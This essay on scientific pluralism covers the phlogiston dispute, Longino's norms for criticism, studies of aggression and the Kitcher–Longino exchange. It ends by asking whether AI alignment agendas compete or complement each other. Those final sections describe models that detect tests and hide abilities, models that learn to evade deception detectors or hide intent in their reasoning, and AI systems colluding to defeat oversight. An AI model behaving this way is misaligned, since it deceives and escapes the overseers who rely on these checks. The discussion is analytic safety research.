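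Kusch's example is the end of the debate in Germany, which Karl Hufbauer had studied. In 1790 and 1791 several phlogiston chemists claimed that freshly made mercury calx gave off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. Chemists in Berlin heated fresh calx many times and always found oxygen. The phlogiston chemists then conceded that oxygen appeared but blamed it on absorbed water, and said that none would appear if the calx were dry enough. This claim was hard to answer because they could take any oxygen as proof of bad drying.

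Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt ended the deadlock in 1793. He used some calx his opponents had sent him, and offered them his own so they could check his results. He worked in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' doctoral students, and obtained gas that weighed as much as the calx had lost. He published the results in a widely read periodical, and the resistance collapsed within months.

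Chang had said there was nothing very sociological in Hufbauer's account. Kusch lists social factors that Chang missed, including the chemists' shared Protestant background, which helped them accept each other as judges, and Hermbstädt's appeal to a wider public. It matters less whether we call these factors social than that they gave people a good reason to change their minds. A German chemist who had never seen the experiment could trust a result obtained with the opponents' own calx in front of the opponents' students.

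However, the experiment settled less than the Germans thought. In Cavendish's theory, water is part of the calx, and when the calx is heated, the metal takes phlogiston back from this water and leaves oxygen behind. Drying the calx first would make no difference. So Hermbstädt had refuted chemists who denied that the calx itself contained the source of the oxygen, but he had not refuted Cavendish. By contrast, Blumenthal and Ladyman argue in *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry* that, in two other cases from the period, experiments which both sides took as turning points did decide between the hypotheses under test.

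In his 2015 reply, Chang admitted that many causes shaped the outcome, including social ones and the convenience of Lavoisier's scheme, but denied that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side. Kusch presents the German case only as a proof of concept, so he has not shown that chemists across Europe had such reasons. Trust also carries the risk that Zollman saw in the ulcer story. If a hundred chemists convert because they all believe the same three colleagues, their agreement adds little to the evidence those three had.

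Kusch's argument is also about what chemists should have believed. Each of them may have had an excellent reason to believe in oxygen, and the field might still have gained from having a few people work on Cavendish's theory. But Chang wants to maintain a system of practice with its own aims, which takes more than having a few people test a theory they doubt. The German case gives no reason to maintain such a system.

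### What chemistry would have found

Chang's claim about energy and electrons depends on what would have happened if phlogiston chemistry had survived. Kusch doubts that its survival would have helped. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors linked phlogiston to electricity, but they disagreed about what either was. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the link, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Chang cites two later scientists in support, William Odling and Gilbert Lewis, but they worked with tidy reconstructions of phlogiston and ignored how much its versions differed.

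Chang's best reply is probably Ritter's theory of water. If the negative electricity in Ritter's theory is phlogiston, the theory is the same as Cavendish's. So a version of phlogiston chemistry did have a possible route into the study of electricity. Chang says that chemists excluded Ritter's theory rather than refuting it, but nobody knows whether more work on it would have led to the discovery of the electron or to a century of confusion about water.

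For Chang to be right, somebody would have had to keep developing a suitable version of phlogiston theory, find the connection with energy or electricity, and do so earlier than other scientists did. If these steps were independent and each had an even chance, all three would happen one time in eight. Those odds might justify paying a few scientists to work on the theory, but they can't support the claim in *Lost in innovation: the case of phlogiston*, a LessWrong post inspired by Chang's book, that Lavoisier's followers delayed this understanding of chemistry "by decades".

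The comparison is also lopsided, because Chang knows which leads from phlogiston theory later turned out well. Gordin notes that Chang openly judges past chemists partly by present knowledge. But a chemist in 1790 could not have known that the shininess of metals was a better clue than, say, the many strange colours Priestley saw when he mixed gases with water. A fair comparison would include the time chemists would have spent on the theory's bad leads and the work on oxygen they would have given up to pursue them.

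Still, the case shows that a consensus can form before anybody has refuted the best version of the losing theory. Kusch's criticisms don't undermine this point, since he grants it in order to argue from trust. But the case does not show that chemists lost anything by agreeing, and we can't learn from the history whether they did, because it happened only once.

People who praise consensus have the same problem. Someone might say that nineteenth-century chemistry flourished because chemists had stopped arguing about phlogiston, but nobody can check how it would have done if they had gone on arguing. Zollman can run his simulation thousands of times and change one thing at a time. A historian might try comparing countries, since the French agreed on oxygen years before the Swedes did, but Swedish chemists could read the French findings, so the two countries are not independent cases.

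## Longino's case for plurality that does not resolve

Helen Longino argues for lasting plurality by looking at fields in which several approaches exist now, mainly the sciences of human behaviour, and asking whether anything obliges their members to settle on one. Her argument does not require guessing how a science would have developed if its members had chosen differently. It starts from the way data support a hypothesis, whereas Chang bases most of his case on what a field gains by keeping several systems of practice.

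### From data to several acceptable accounts

Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone get into more fights. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino points out that this correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the fighting only if the researchers assume that hormones regulate behaviour. If they assumed that hormone levels respond to behaviour, the same measurements would support a different conclusion. She calls these background assumptions. Researchers can test one of them, for instance by injecting people with the hormone and watching what they do, but that experiment relies on further assumptions, such as that the injected hormone acts like the natural one.

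Longino's argument relies on data underdetermining theories, but only in the ordinary sense that a set of measurements doesn't settle what produced them. It doesn't need the rare and rather contrived cases some philosophers have in mind, in which two theories contradict each other but agree about every possible observation. She still thinks that observation and experiment are the best grounds scientists have for judging a theory, so a poor fit with the data counts against a hypothesis whatever anyone assumes.

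Scientists seldom state their background assumptions, and social values can enter through them unnoticed. *The Third Way*, Kitcher's (2002) review of one of Longino's books, gives an example. Before the 1970s, studies of dominance in monkeys and apes concentrated on fights between males. When more women entered the field, they found that apparently subordinate males often fathered offspring by making friends with females. The earlier researchers had made an assumption about which encounters were worth recording, though what they recorded may have been accurate.

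Communities may also choose between hypotheses by different standards. Kuhn's scientists share five standards but disagree about how to weigh them. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino compares his list with the standards she finds in the work of feminist scientists and critics of science. Both lists include agreement with the data. The second list has novelty instead of consistency with accepted theories, since theories that have long neglected women are a poor guide to what a new theory should look like. It also replaces simplicity, which often means having few basic kinds of thing, with a preference for theories that treat several kinds of thing as equally real. Longino doubts that any of these standards, apart from agreement with the data, leads to the truth in every setting.

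Suppose that two communities with different assumptions criticise each other. A community that learns that one of its assumptions is optional should become less confident, but Longino thinks it has to give the assumption up only if it conflicts with data the community accepts, or with the community's other assumptions, values or goals. So both communities may answer every criticism and still disagree.

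The last premise is that some processes may be too complex for any one approach to capture. To find out how genes affect an organism's development, biologists keep the environment constant, so they learn nothing about the environment's effects. To study those effects, they have to keep the genes constant. Longino concludes that a natural process, especially a complex one, can have more than one correct account, and that these accounts may not all fit into a single consistent one.

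The premises about assumptions and standards show that a plurality can be respectable, because several communities can disagree without any of them reasoning badly, but not that it will last, since new data may undermine one side's assumptions. Only the premise about complexity gives a reason to expect permanence, and Longino doesn't claim to know in advance where it holds. She describes her theory of knowledge as "open to pluralism", meaning that it doesn't presuppose monism.

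### The four norms

If scientists can't avoid assumptions that the data don't settle, something has to prevent each of them from believing whatever they like. Longino's answer is criticism from people who assume something else. In her account, a community's agreement counts as knowledge only if the community meets four conditions:

- It has recognised forums, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
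- It takes up criticism, so that its beliefs and theories change over time in response.
- It has public standards by which anyone can judge its work, and people can criticise the standards too.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't result from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters.

Longino later called the fourth condition tempered equality. It requires a community to include all relevant points of view, but a person's authority on a question can still depend on their training and record.

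These norms require more than tolerance. Longino's norm of uptake does not let a field publish its dissenters and never reply to them, whereas what Chang calls tolerant pluralism would, since the members of each system may be dogmatic as long as they leave the others alone. The norms also describe the mutual criticism that Zollman's model leaves out. In a community that followed them, a larger audience for Palmer's ulcer study would have included more people who might ask about his stain, and John Lykoudis would have had a forum for his results with antibiotics.

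The norms alone do not produce plurality, because a community could satisfy all four and agree about everything. In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino (2001) traces her emphasis on criticism to John Stuart Mill and Charles Sanders Peirce. Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even a true opinion is unlikely to be the whole truth. Peirce thought that investigation, carried far enough, would settle any clear question. Longino agrees with both that people need critics, but she doesn't share Peirce's confidence that criticism will eventually settle such questions.

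She has one argument for permanent diversity that comes from the norms alone. Nobody inside a community will criticise an assumption they all share, and good habits of criticism may even make it look safer than it is. The community therefore needs critics who don't share it. Like Feyerabend's argument about tests, this one still applies after a theory wins. But it requires only informed outsiders, who could work in a neighbouring field and need not have a rival theory as good as the community's own.

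Kitcher likes the democratic ideal behind the norms but thinks Longino does not separate two reasons for it. Excluding people may deprive a field of the correct hypothesis, as it did in the study of primates, and may also leave their needs out of the choice of what to study. Medical research, for instance, concentrates on the illnesses of rich countries and neglects infections that kill far more people elsewhere. The first problem calls for a wider range of researchers, and the second for a wider range of people deciding what to fund. The first reason weakens once a field has found and tested the missing hypothesis, but the second lasts because people with different needs will go on wanting different research.

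### Four ways to study aggression

Longino's main evidence that some subjects need several accounts comes from research on human behaviour. She discusses this research in the 2006 collection *Scientific Pluralism* and at full length in *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), which covers aggression and sexuality. In *Knowledge for What?* (2012), she describes typical studies of aggression.

Quantitative behaviour geneticists compare relatives. In one study, they gave a personality questionnaire to 331 pairs of twins raised together and 71 pairs raised apart. They estimated that antisocial or aggressive behaviour had a heritability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in that behaviour across a population goes with genetic differences. Molecular geneticists look for particular genes. In the early 1990s they studied a Dutch family in which 14 men had episodes of aggression. The men shared a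 variant of a gene for an enzyme that helps process serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

Neurobiologists study the brain directly. One team wanted to know whether aggression goes with producing too little serotonin or with responding weakly to it. They gave ten people a drug that blocks serotonin receptors, then gave them and five others a drug that imitates serotonin. The response was weaker in the people with blocked receptors, which suggested that the receptors matter more than the supply. Social researchers study upbringing and circumstances. One study compared 416 adults who had been abused as children with 283 who had no record of abuse. In the first group, 13.5% had a diagnosis of antisocial personality, compared with 7.1% in the second.

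Longino draws a grid of eight kinds of possible cause: particular genes, the whole genome, conditions in the womb, the body's chemistry, the structure of the brain, experiences that siblings share, experiences they don't, and social and economic status. Each approach studies a few of these and has to assume something about the rest.

| Approach | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
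| Quantitative behaviour genetics | How alike relatives are | Genetic influences are separable from all the others |
| Molecular behaviour genetics | Gene variants that people with the trait share | The sample is large enough, and the trait's frequency in the population is known |
| Neurobiology | Brain structure and chemistry | Differences in the brain came before the behaviour and contribute to it |
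| Social and environmental research | Family, school, class and abuse | People are genetically alike, or their differences average out |

Most researchers accept that all these causes matter, but they disagree about which matters most and how to measure it. They can't settle this by comparing their results because of the assumptions in the table. If violent parents hit their children and also pass on genes that make the children violent, a twin study may attribute to the genes an effect that a study of abuse attributes to the beatings. Adding the two results would then count some of the same violence twice.

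Even the figure of 0.8 depends on things the geneticists don't study. Suppose genes and surroundings vary independently and their effects add up. If genes contribute 4 units of variation and surroundings 1 unit, the heritability is 4/5, or 0.8. In a country where people's surroundings differ more and contribute 4 units, it is 4/8, or 0.5, although the genes work in the same way. Longino cites a review of twin studies in which the estimates range from 0 to 0.84. She also notices that researchers confuse the genetic share of the differences in a population with the genetic share of the behaviour itself, which is often a meaningless quantity.

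The problem gets worse if causes interact. Suppose 25% of people who both carry a certain gene and suffered abuse become violent, compared with 5% of everyone else. If half the population carries the gene and a tenth suffered abuse, a geneticist will find violence in 7% of carriers and 5% of others, a gap of two points. A social researcher will find it in 15% of abused people and 5% of others, a gap of ten points, and may conclude that abuse matters five times as much as the gene. If instead a tenth of the population carries the gene and half suffered abuse, the geneticist will find a gap of ten points and the social researcher a gap of two, even though the gene and the abuse affect each kind of person the same way in both populations. The two gaps also add up to only 12 points, although people with both causes have a risk 20 points higher than everyone else.

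Longino concludes that each approach works in "a different causal universe" and that nobody can rank them by comparing their results. Her evidence supports the slightly weaker conclusion that no approach's own data can show that it should replace the others. Someone who expected behaviour genetics to replace social research, or the reverse, has therefore misunderstood both. But her evidence doesn't rule out ranking them with different data.

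The researchers may also not be explaining the same thing. Some measure aggression by answers to a questionnaire, others by a family history of violent episodes or a psychiatric diagnosis. Sexual orientation is also hard to define, because grouping people by whom they desire, whom they have slept with or what they call themselves puts some of them in different groups. According to a review of her 2013 book *Studying Human Behavior* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Longino argues that the approaches define such behaviours in multiple ways. This is a good reason not to merge their results, but it also weakens the claim that they give conflicting accounts of one subject, since an explanation of what people write on a questionnaire can't contradict an explanation of a diagnosis.

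### Could a larger study measure everything?

The invented example is confusing only because each researcher measures either the gene or the abuse. A study that measured both in the same people would resolve the confusion by finding four groups, one with a risk of 25% and the others with a risk of 5%. In *Pluralism, social action and the causal space of human behavior* (Tabery, Preda and Longino 2014), a symposium on Longino's book, the philosopher James Tabery argues that researchers have already done something like this for depression.

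Tabery's history begins in the 1980s, when twin studies suggested that genes contribute to depression and other studies suggested that stressful events such as divorce and illness also contribute. Neurobiologists then linked depression to the protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Klaus-Peter Lesch and his colleagues found that the gene for this protein comes in a short and a long form, and that cells with two long copies absorb serotonin twice as efficiently. The gene alone explained only 3 to 4% of the variation in behaviour. Terrie Moffitt and Avshalom Caspi then recorded which forms of the gene people had and the stressful events in their lives. About 40% of people with two short copies and at least four such events had an episode of major depression. People with two long copies were much less susceptible to stress.

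In Tabery's view, each approach used the results of the others and none became redundant, because neurobiology could not replace the twin studies or the research on stress. He concludes that a plurality can be both integrated and permanent. He objects that Longino makes people choose between integration and permanence, since she treats the integration that he and Sandra Mitchell defend as a temporary step toward monism. Longino had also said that Moffitt and Caspi's method applies only to psychiatric disorders. Tabery replies that they have used it to study IQ and that others have used it to study memory.

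The example would help Tabery more if the result were secure. As he acknowledges, attempts to repeat it had mixed results, and of the first three papers to pool these attempts, two found no effect and one found it. Larger studies since then have generally failed to find it. This shows that combining several approaches in one study can produce a neat explanation before there is reliable evidence for it, though it doesn't show that joint studies can't work.

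There is also a practical limit to studying all eight of Longino's kinds of cause together. A study that sorted people into two levels of each would have 256 groups, and with 100 people per group it would need 25,600 people. With three levels, it would have 6,561 groups and need about 656,000 people. The real number would be higher because some combinations are rare, and researchers would have to collect brain scans, family histories and genetic samples from everyone. Statistical models can reduce the numbers, but only by assuming that most of the causes don't interact, which is the kind of assumption Longino wants researchers to notice.

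These are difficulties of size, cost and measurement, and some have already become smaller. They support the prediction that research on behaviour will need several approaches for a long time, but not the stronger claim in Longino's 2013 book, which Tabery quotes, that the accounts are "not integratable into a single comprehensive account". To establish that, she would have to show that the difficulties will remain however good the studies become.

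### The exchange with Kitcher

In 2002 Kitcher and Longino reviewed each other's books in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. By then Kitcher was no longer defending monism. He admitted that his 1993 book had come close to it, and he now doubted whether the idea of one complete and true account of nature made sense. In his review he wrote that Longino's pluralism seemed "unclear and unmotivated", while she thought his new pluralism was too weak.

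Kitcher's pluralism is like a collection of maps. A map of underground railways and a map of hills leave out different things, and both can be accurate. What a map should show depends on people's interests, but its accuracy depends on the landscape. Kitcher finds this plurality no more mysterious than Longino's belonging to both a philosophy department and a centre for feminist studies. Maps like these are easy to reconcile, but Longino had written that scientists' accounts might be irreconcilable.

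Kitcher thought Longino came closest to an explanation when she remarked that a statement is true only in a context. Two statements from different contexts would then conflict only if somebody constructed a wider context that included both. Kitcher answered that philosophers had known for decades that scientists can use the same word for different things. If two biologists mean different things by "gene", their statements may both be true even though they sound contradictory, and there is nothing to reconcile.

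Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, reduces their disagreement to one claim. He accepts that scientists need many ways of representing nature, that no complete account is possible, and that the theories scientists use at any given time probably contradict each other somewhere. But he holds that all correct representations must be consistent with each other. His example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons stay in certain orbits and jump between them. According to the electromagnetic theory of the time, an orbiting electron should lose energy and fall into the nucleus. Physicists used both theories, but they took the contradiction as a reason to look for something better. Kitcher thinks this is the usual response and asks Longino for a clear example in which it would be wrong.

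Longino's later work contains two possible answers. One is that Kitcher has the burden of proof backwards. A theory of knowledge shouldn't assume that all correct accounts of a process fit together, because nobody can know this before investigating the process. She doesn't have to prove that some of them fail to fit, as long as she leaves the possibility open. This is a fair defense of her theory of knowledge, but it leaves her pluralism as a possibility without a known example. Kitcher could also reply that we know without any investigation that contradictory statements can't both be true.

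The other answer is the research on behaviour, which is the kind of detailed example Kitcher requested, but it doesn't refute him. The heritability of 0.8 and the doubled rate of antisocial personality among abused children are consistent once we state the conditions under which each was measured. The unqualified claims that aggression is mostly genetic and that it is mostly a result of upbringing do contradict each other, but neither set of studies justifies such a claim. On this reading, Kitcher and Longino could both be right, because he claims that the truths are compatible and she claims that nobody will ever combine the qualified results into one account.

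The dispute between Kitcher and Longino matters less to whether diversity should end than either of them suggests. Kitcher's modest pluralism already allows several accounts to last as long as people have several uses for them, the way a railway map and a map of hills both stay in use. The dispute matters when two results that scientists accept actually contradict each other. Kitcher advises treating the contradiction as a problem to solve, and the history of the Bohr atom supports him. Two communities that took Longino's stronger statements as permission to leave a contradiction alone might miss a discovery, although her own norm of uptake should stop them from ignoring it.

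### The world or the researchers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Longino with Angela Potochnik, a philosopher of science who attributes lasting differences between approaches in biology to lasting differences in what biologists want to know, rather than to the world itself. On Potochnik's view, a phenomenon contains many causal patterns, and researchers choose which to study. Two groups can study different patterns for decades without disagreeing about what the world is like.

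The two explanations predict different things. If all aggression researchers came to share one goal, such as predicting which teenagers will commit violent crimes, Potochnik's reason for expecting several approaches would disappear. Longino's would remain, because the subject would be just as complex. If instead a huge joint study produced a single account of all eight kinds of cause, Longino's reason would disappear but Potochnik's would remain. A drug company would still want to know about receptors and a social worker about families, and both would probably use simpler models that left out most of the joint account.

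Potochnik's explanation is easier to check, because researchers can say what they want to know, whereas it is hard to tell a subject that is too complex from one that scientists have not yet understood. But the plurality it explains is less sure to last, because researchers' interests change, and funders can change them quickly.

Longino has moved some way towards this view. In 2012 she wrote that pluralism alone doesn't tell anyone how to use the findings of different approaches. She wrote that it needs a form of pragmatism, which matches each approach to the questions it can answer and to the questions that matter in practice. The study of abused children suggests helping such children early. Another study, in which researchers observed 44 families with boys of eight or nine doing tasks together, suggests coaching parents. Someone deciding how to spend a prevention budget can use both findings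 without knowing what share of aggression is genetic.

Longino's most cautious position is the "pluralist stance", which she took with Stephen Kellert and Kenneth Waters as editors of the 2006 collection. People who adopt it stop assuming that every subject must have a single complete account, but they don't assume that every subject needs several. They look at the results of research to find out which subjects need more than one. In his review of the collection, Hull reports that the editors wanted case studies detailed enough to count as evidence. He thought that four of the papers met this standard and that Longino's paper on behaviour was somewhat less detailed. Her 2013 book goes a long way towards answering that complaint.

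The stance has a weakness, which is that evidence can't prove as much for pluralism as it can against it. A successful unified theory shows that a subject didn't need several accounts, but a failure to unify them shows only that nobody has managed it yet. In 1840, chemists had several systems of atomic chemistry that they had failed to unify for decades, but by the 1860s they had combined three of them. So a careful observer can report that a field needs several approaches now, but can rarely say that it always will. The stance therefore supports the weakest pluralist claim, that nobody should set an end date for plurality in advance, much better than it supports a plurality that never resolves.

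### Dissent that does harm

Under Longino's norms, communities should include dissenters and respond to them, but some dissenters do damage. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, discusses Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS and so drew attention to the few researchers who denied it. His doubts threatened the treatment of people in the middle of an epidemic. People who deny human-caused climate change raise the same problem, because governments may put off action while scientists answer them. Hicks objects in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* that if objectivity requires a diversity of views, Longino seems to want scientific communities to cultivate racists, including Nazi race scientists.

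Her norms contain some replies. The usual one is that the norm of uptake binds dissenters too. Someone who claims that the sun is causing the recent warming deserves the answer that satellite measurements since the late 1970s show no upward trend in the sun's output. If he repeats the claim without addressing the measurements, he has stopped taking part in the exchange that the norms protect. Under the third norm, a community also has to answer only the criticism that affects its own goals. And the fourth norm forbids agreement that rests on economic power, so it can hardly protect disagreement that rests on company money, such as the doubts about smoking that tobacco companies funded.

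These replies work better after dissenters have been heard than before. An editor who received Lykoudis's paper on antibiotics for ulcers in 1960 could not easily have told him apart from someone like the later AIDS dissenters. Both disagreed with nearly everybody and claimed to have evidence. Under Longino's norms, both get a forum, and the community then distinguishes them by how well they respond to criticism, which takes time that patients may not have. The community also has to judge for itself whether it has answered critics who accuse it of not listening. Criticism from outside the community, which Longino asks for, helps with this, but outsiders will usually know less about the subject.

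Answering people is also different from funding them or acting on their advice. Longino's norms require a climate scientist to reply to a serious objection, but they don't require a government to wait until the reply satisfies everyone before acting, or a research council to pay for work on an objection that scientists have answered many times. Hicks's worry applies more to the duty to include all relevant perspectives, because a community has to decide which perspectives are relevant.

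Hicks thinks the appeal to uptake misses what is wrong with racist science. Hicks considers a Nazi's odious moral views sufficient reason to marginalise him, even if he politely answers every criticism. Kitcher has proposed a more limited restriction. He thinks that in some fields political bias pushes research towards conclusions that threaten the freedom of underprivileged groups, and that Mill's own concern for people's freedom to live as they choose then justifies limits on inquiry. Eigi's *Two Millian Arguments* examines this proposal alongside Longino's reading of Mill.

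Both proposals use moral judgements to decide whom to hear. Longino can accept this, since she thinks values affect science anyway. But the proposals work better for the racist than for the climate sceptic. Many people who doubt that humans are warming the planet hold no odious views, and their mistake threatens nearly everybody, so the case for ignoring them has to rest on how they have responded to the evidence.

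## Whether alignment agendas are rivals or parts of one answer

How long alignment research should keep its different agendas depends on which of them conflict, and philosophers of science have no agreed way to tell. Ross defines a conflict as a difference between approaches that poses a problem and therefore can't last, while a mere difference poses no problem and can last. He argues that a pluralist has to be able to distinguish the two, and that neither Longino nor Chang does so firmly.

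Astronomy has both rival accounts and accounts that fit together. Optical and infrared telescopes produce different images of the Milky Way, but astronomers don't have to choose between them, because the instruments record different kinds of light. Nobody can photograph the whole galaxy from outside, so astronomers also build computer models of it. Ruphy found that the two most popular models fit the data extremely well but disagree about the galaxy's main parts. If both describe our galaxy, at least one is wrong. Ruphy responds that each represents a hypothetical galaxy that resembles ours in some respects, but a determined pluralist could explain away almost any conflict this way.

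On Longino's account, two communities that share no standards can't usefully criticise each other, so nothing obliges them to settle their differences. On Chang's, two systems of practice can't conflict directly unless they contribute to the same goal. Ross objects that both accounts give people less reason to see a conflict the more two approaches differ, whereas scientists are more likely to see one. In the early twentieth century, for example, naturalists who studied organisms in the wild thought species varied continuously over long periods, while experimentalists thought variation came in sudden leaps within a generation. Both groups treated this as a conflict until the synthesis of the 1920s to 1940s, which included Theodosius Dobzhansky's 1937 book arguing that Darwin's evolution and Mendel's genetics were compatible. Biologists now accept that small, discrete changes in genes produce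 gradual change.

Ross thinks this kind of friction helps science succeed. But scientists can't tell which differences are conflicts by habitually assuming a conflict, and biologists took decades to find out that this one wasn't.

### Four tests

For a pair of research agendas, four questions do most of the work:

- Would the success of one make the other unnecessary?
- Do they rest on contradictory claims about the same thing?
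- Does using one undermine the other?
- Do they only compete for money and people?

Two methods are most clearly rivals when the success of either would make the other unnecessary, as with the two methods by which Kitcher's chemists could find the structure of a molecule. Sometimes this may be true in only one direction. A proof that an AI system will never cause a disaster would make most monitoring of it unnecessary, but good monitoring wouldn't make the proof worthless. It also depends on how reliable people can expect a method to be, since one that works nine times in ten still leaves a good deal for another to do.

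Agendas are programmes of work, so they cannot contradict each other as claims can. But two agendas may rest on incompatible predictions about future AI, at least one of which will turn out to be wrong. Until then, the field can divide its effort between the two agendas.

A field can develop two techniques that nobody should apply to the same AI model because one undermines the other. Doctors, for example, want both penicillin and tetracycline available, even though the two together can work worse than penicillin alone, because penicillin kills bacteria that are growing and tetracycline stops them growing. If two agendas pass all these tests, they compete only for money and people, and the remaining problem is how to divide these between them.

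The question about success runs into the difficulty Ross found. People with different aims count different things as success, so anyone who asks the question has to state an aim first. This is less of a problem for the question about undermining. If one group's method makes another group's method fail by the second group's own standards, the two groups conflict even if they share no standards. For example, a factory that pollutes a river conflicts with the fishermen downstream even if its owners have no interest in fishing.

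### How the field divides its work

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, is the largest recent survey of the field. It sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter reported that one entry listed three works under invented titles. So the survey is more reliable on what kinds of work exist than on particular papers.

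This section uses five kinds of work as examples. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for instance by linking patterns in its activity to concepts. Scalable oversight, which *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists as a separate area, covers ways to supervise AI when people can't practically check its work themselves. Training methods that instil values use human ratings or written principles to shape how a model behaves. Agent foundations researchers try to define ideas such as agency and abstraction mathematically, for use in plans to align a superintelligence. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

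The map's main headings mostly sort agendas by method, such as looking inside the model, trying to prove things about it or getting other AI systems to help. This can make one activity look like two. For example, changing a model's internal activity to steer its answers is listed both among the methods for controlling behaviour and under interpretability.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* divides the field by problem instead, using thirteen challenges from a 2023 list by the researcher davidad. The reviewers link 29 agendas to the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 to the problem that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. They link three to the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe system first, and none to the problem that plans good enough to solve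 alignment may be too complex for people to check. These links are the reviewers' guesses about where an agenda might help, and the list reflects one view of the field.

Agendas under the same heading in this division might replace each other, while agendas under different headings look like parts of one answer. This impression depends on how narrow the headings are. A researcher who splits "fooling supervisors" into lying, hiding abilities and cheating on tests will see parts of one answer where someone else sees competitors. Evaluations have no heading of their own. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says they help with none of the listed problems and calls them "a barometer for risk".

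Large developers tend to describe their methods as layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle of its safety approach. This means using several protections at once, so that a system stays safe if some fail. Google DeepMind also appealed to defence in depth in a 2025 paper on its technical plans, though specifically for misuse, where people use AI to do harm.

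### Agendas that need each other

Evaluations and interpretability are an example of complementary agendas. An evaluator sees only what a model does during the test. If the model can tell it is being tested, it may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Researchers who can read some of its internal activity may notice this. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, people in that agenda hope to build tools that detect hidden goals. They also need evaluations, because a lie detector should not be trusted until it has been tested on a model known to be lying.

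Interpretability could in principle make evaluations unnecessary if researchers learned to read all of a model's abilities and tendencies from its internals. Unless that happens, each agenda provides something the other lacks, and their claims don't contradict each other.

Alignment agendas can still undermine each other if developers use the same deception detector both to train a model and to check it. If a developer penalises a model whenever the detector reports deception, the model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. The detector would give the same reading in both cases. Dung and Mai raise this worry about training that relies on a model's internal representations.

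A similar problem affects the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Some researchers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, while others might train models to keep it inoffensive. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from OpenAI researchers that such training may teach a model to hide its intent. The two agendas share an aim, but a developer who pursues both on the same model may end up with less safety than one who only monitors.

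### Whether the techniques fail together

Developers stack protections because no layer is reliable enough to make the others unnecessary, though they would be happy if any one layer were enough. The layers are therefore neither rivals nor parts of one answer. Dung and Mai contrast this approach with an older picture of alignment research as the search for a single, extremely dependable technique.

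They illustrate the gain with arithmetic. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, if they fail independently and a disaster happens only when all ten fail. If all ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times the risk with the single technique. Even a small overlap would remove most of the gain, because a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten makes the risk at least 1%, however independent the techniques are otherwise.

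Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by comparing seven techniques with seven ways in which a technique might fail. Four of the techniques fit fairly easily into the way companies train language models now:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it towards the answers they prefer.
- In training with AI feedback, another model does the rating according to written principles.
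- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will outperform its supervisor.
- In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

The other three would need larger changes. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

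The table below gives their verdicts. "Cost" means that developers may refuse to use the technique because it is expensive or makes models perform worse. "Leaps" means that AI abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. "Deception" means that models may learn early to pretend to be aligned, and "collusion" means that AI systems may cooperate to defeat the technique. "Spillover" means that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many others. "Judging" means that checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. "Generalising" means that a model may learn the wrong lesson from its alignment training and apply it in new situations.

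| Technique | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | safe | may fail | may fail | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| AI feedback | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Weak-to-strong | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Debate | unclear | may fail | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
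| Representation engineering | safe | safe | may fail | safe | safe | safe | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | unclear | safe | unclear | safe | safe | safe |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | may fail |

The three cheap training methods at the top have almost the same weaknesses, so using all three leaves a developer exposed to the same five conditions as using human feedback alone. Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, because only one condition, the way a model generalises, may defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them.

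These verdicts come from argument and published work, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. "May fail" means only that the chance of failure in that condition is not negligible. If two techniques each fail independently in 5% of cases where a condition holds, both fail in one such case in 400. A shared weakness is therefore a reason to suspect that two techniques will fail together, but it doesn't measure how often. Some entries are also doubtful. For instance, Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

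Cost doesn't combine like the other conditions either. Representation engineering can make up for debate's weakness against collusion, but it can't make debate cheaper. If a company decides that debate is too expensive, it is left with only representation engineering, which has two known weaknesses.

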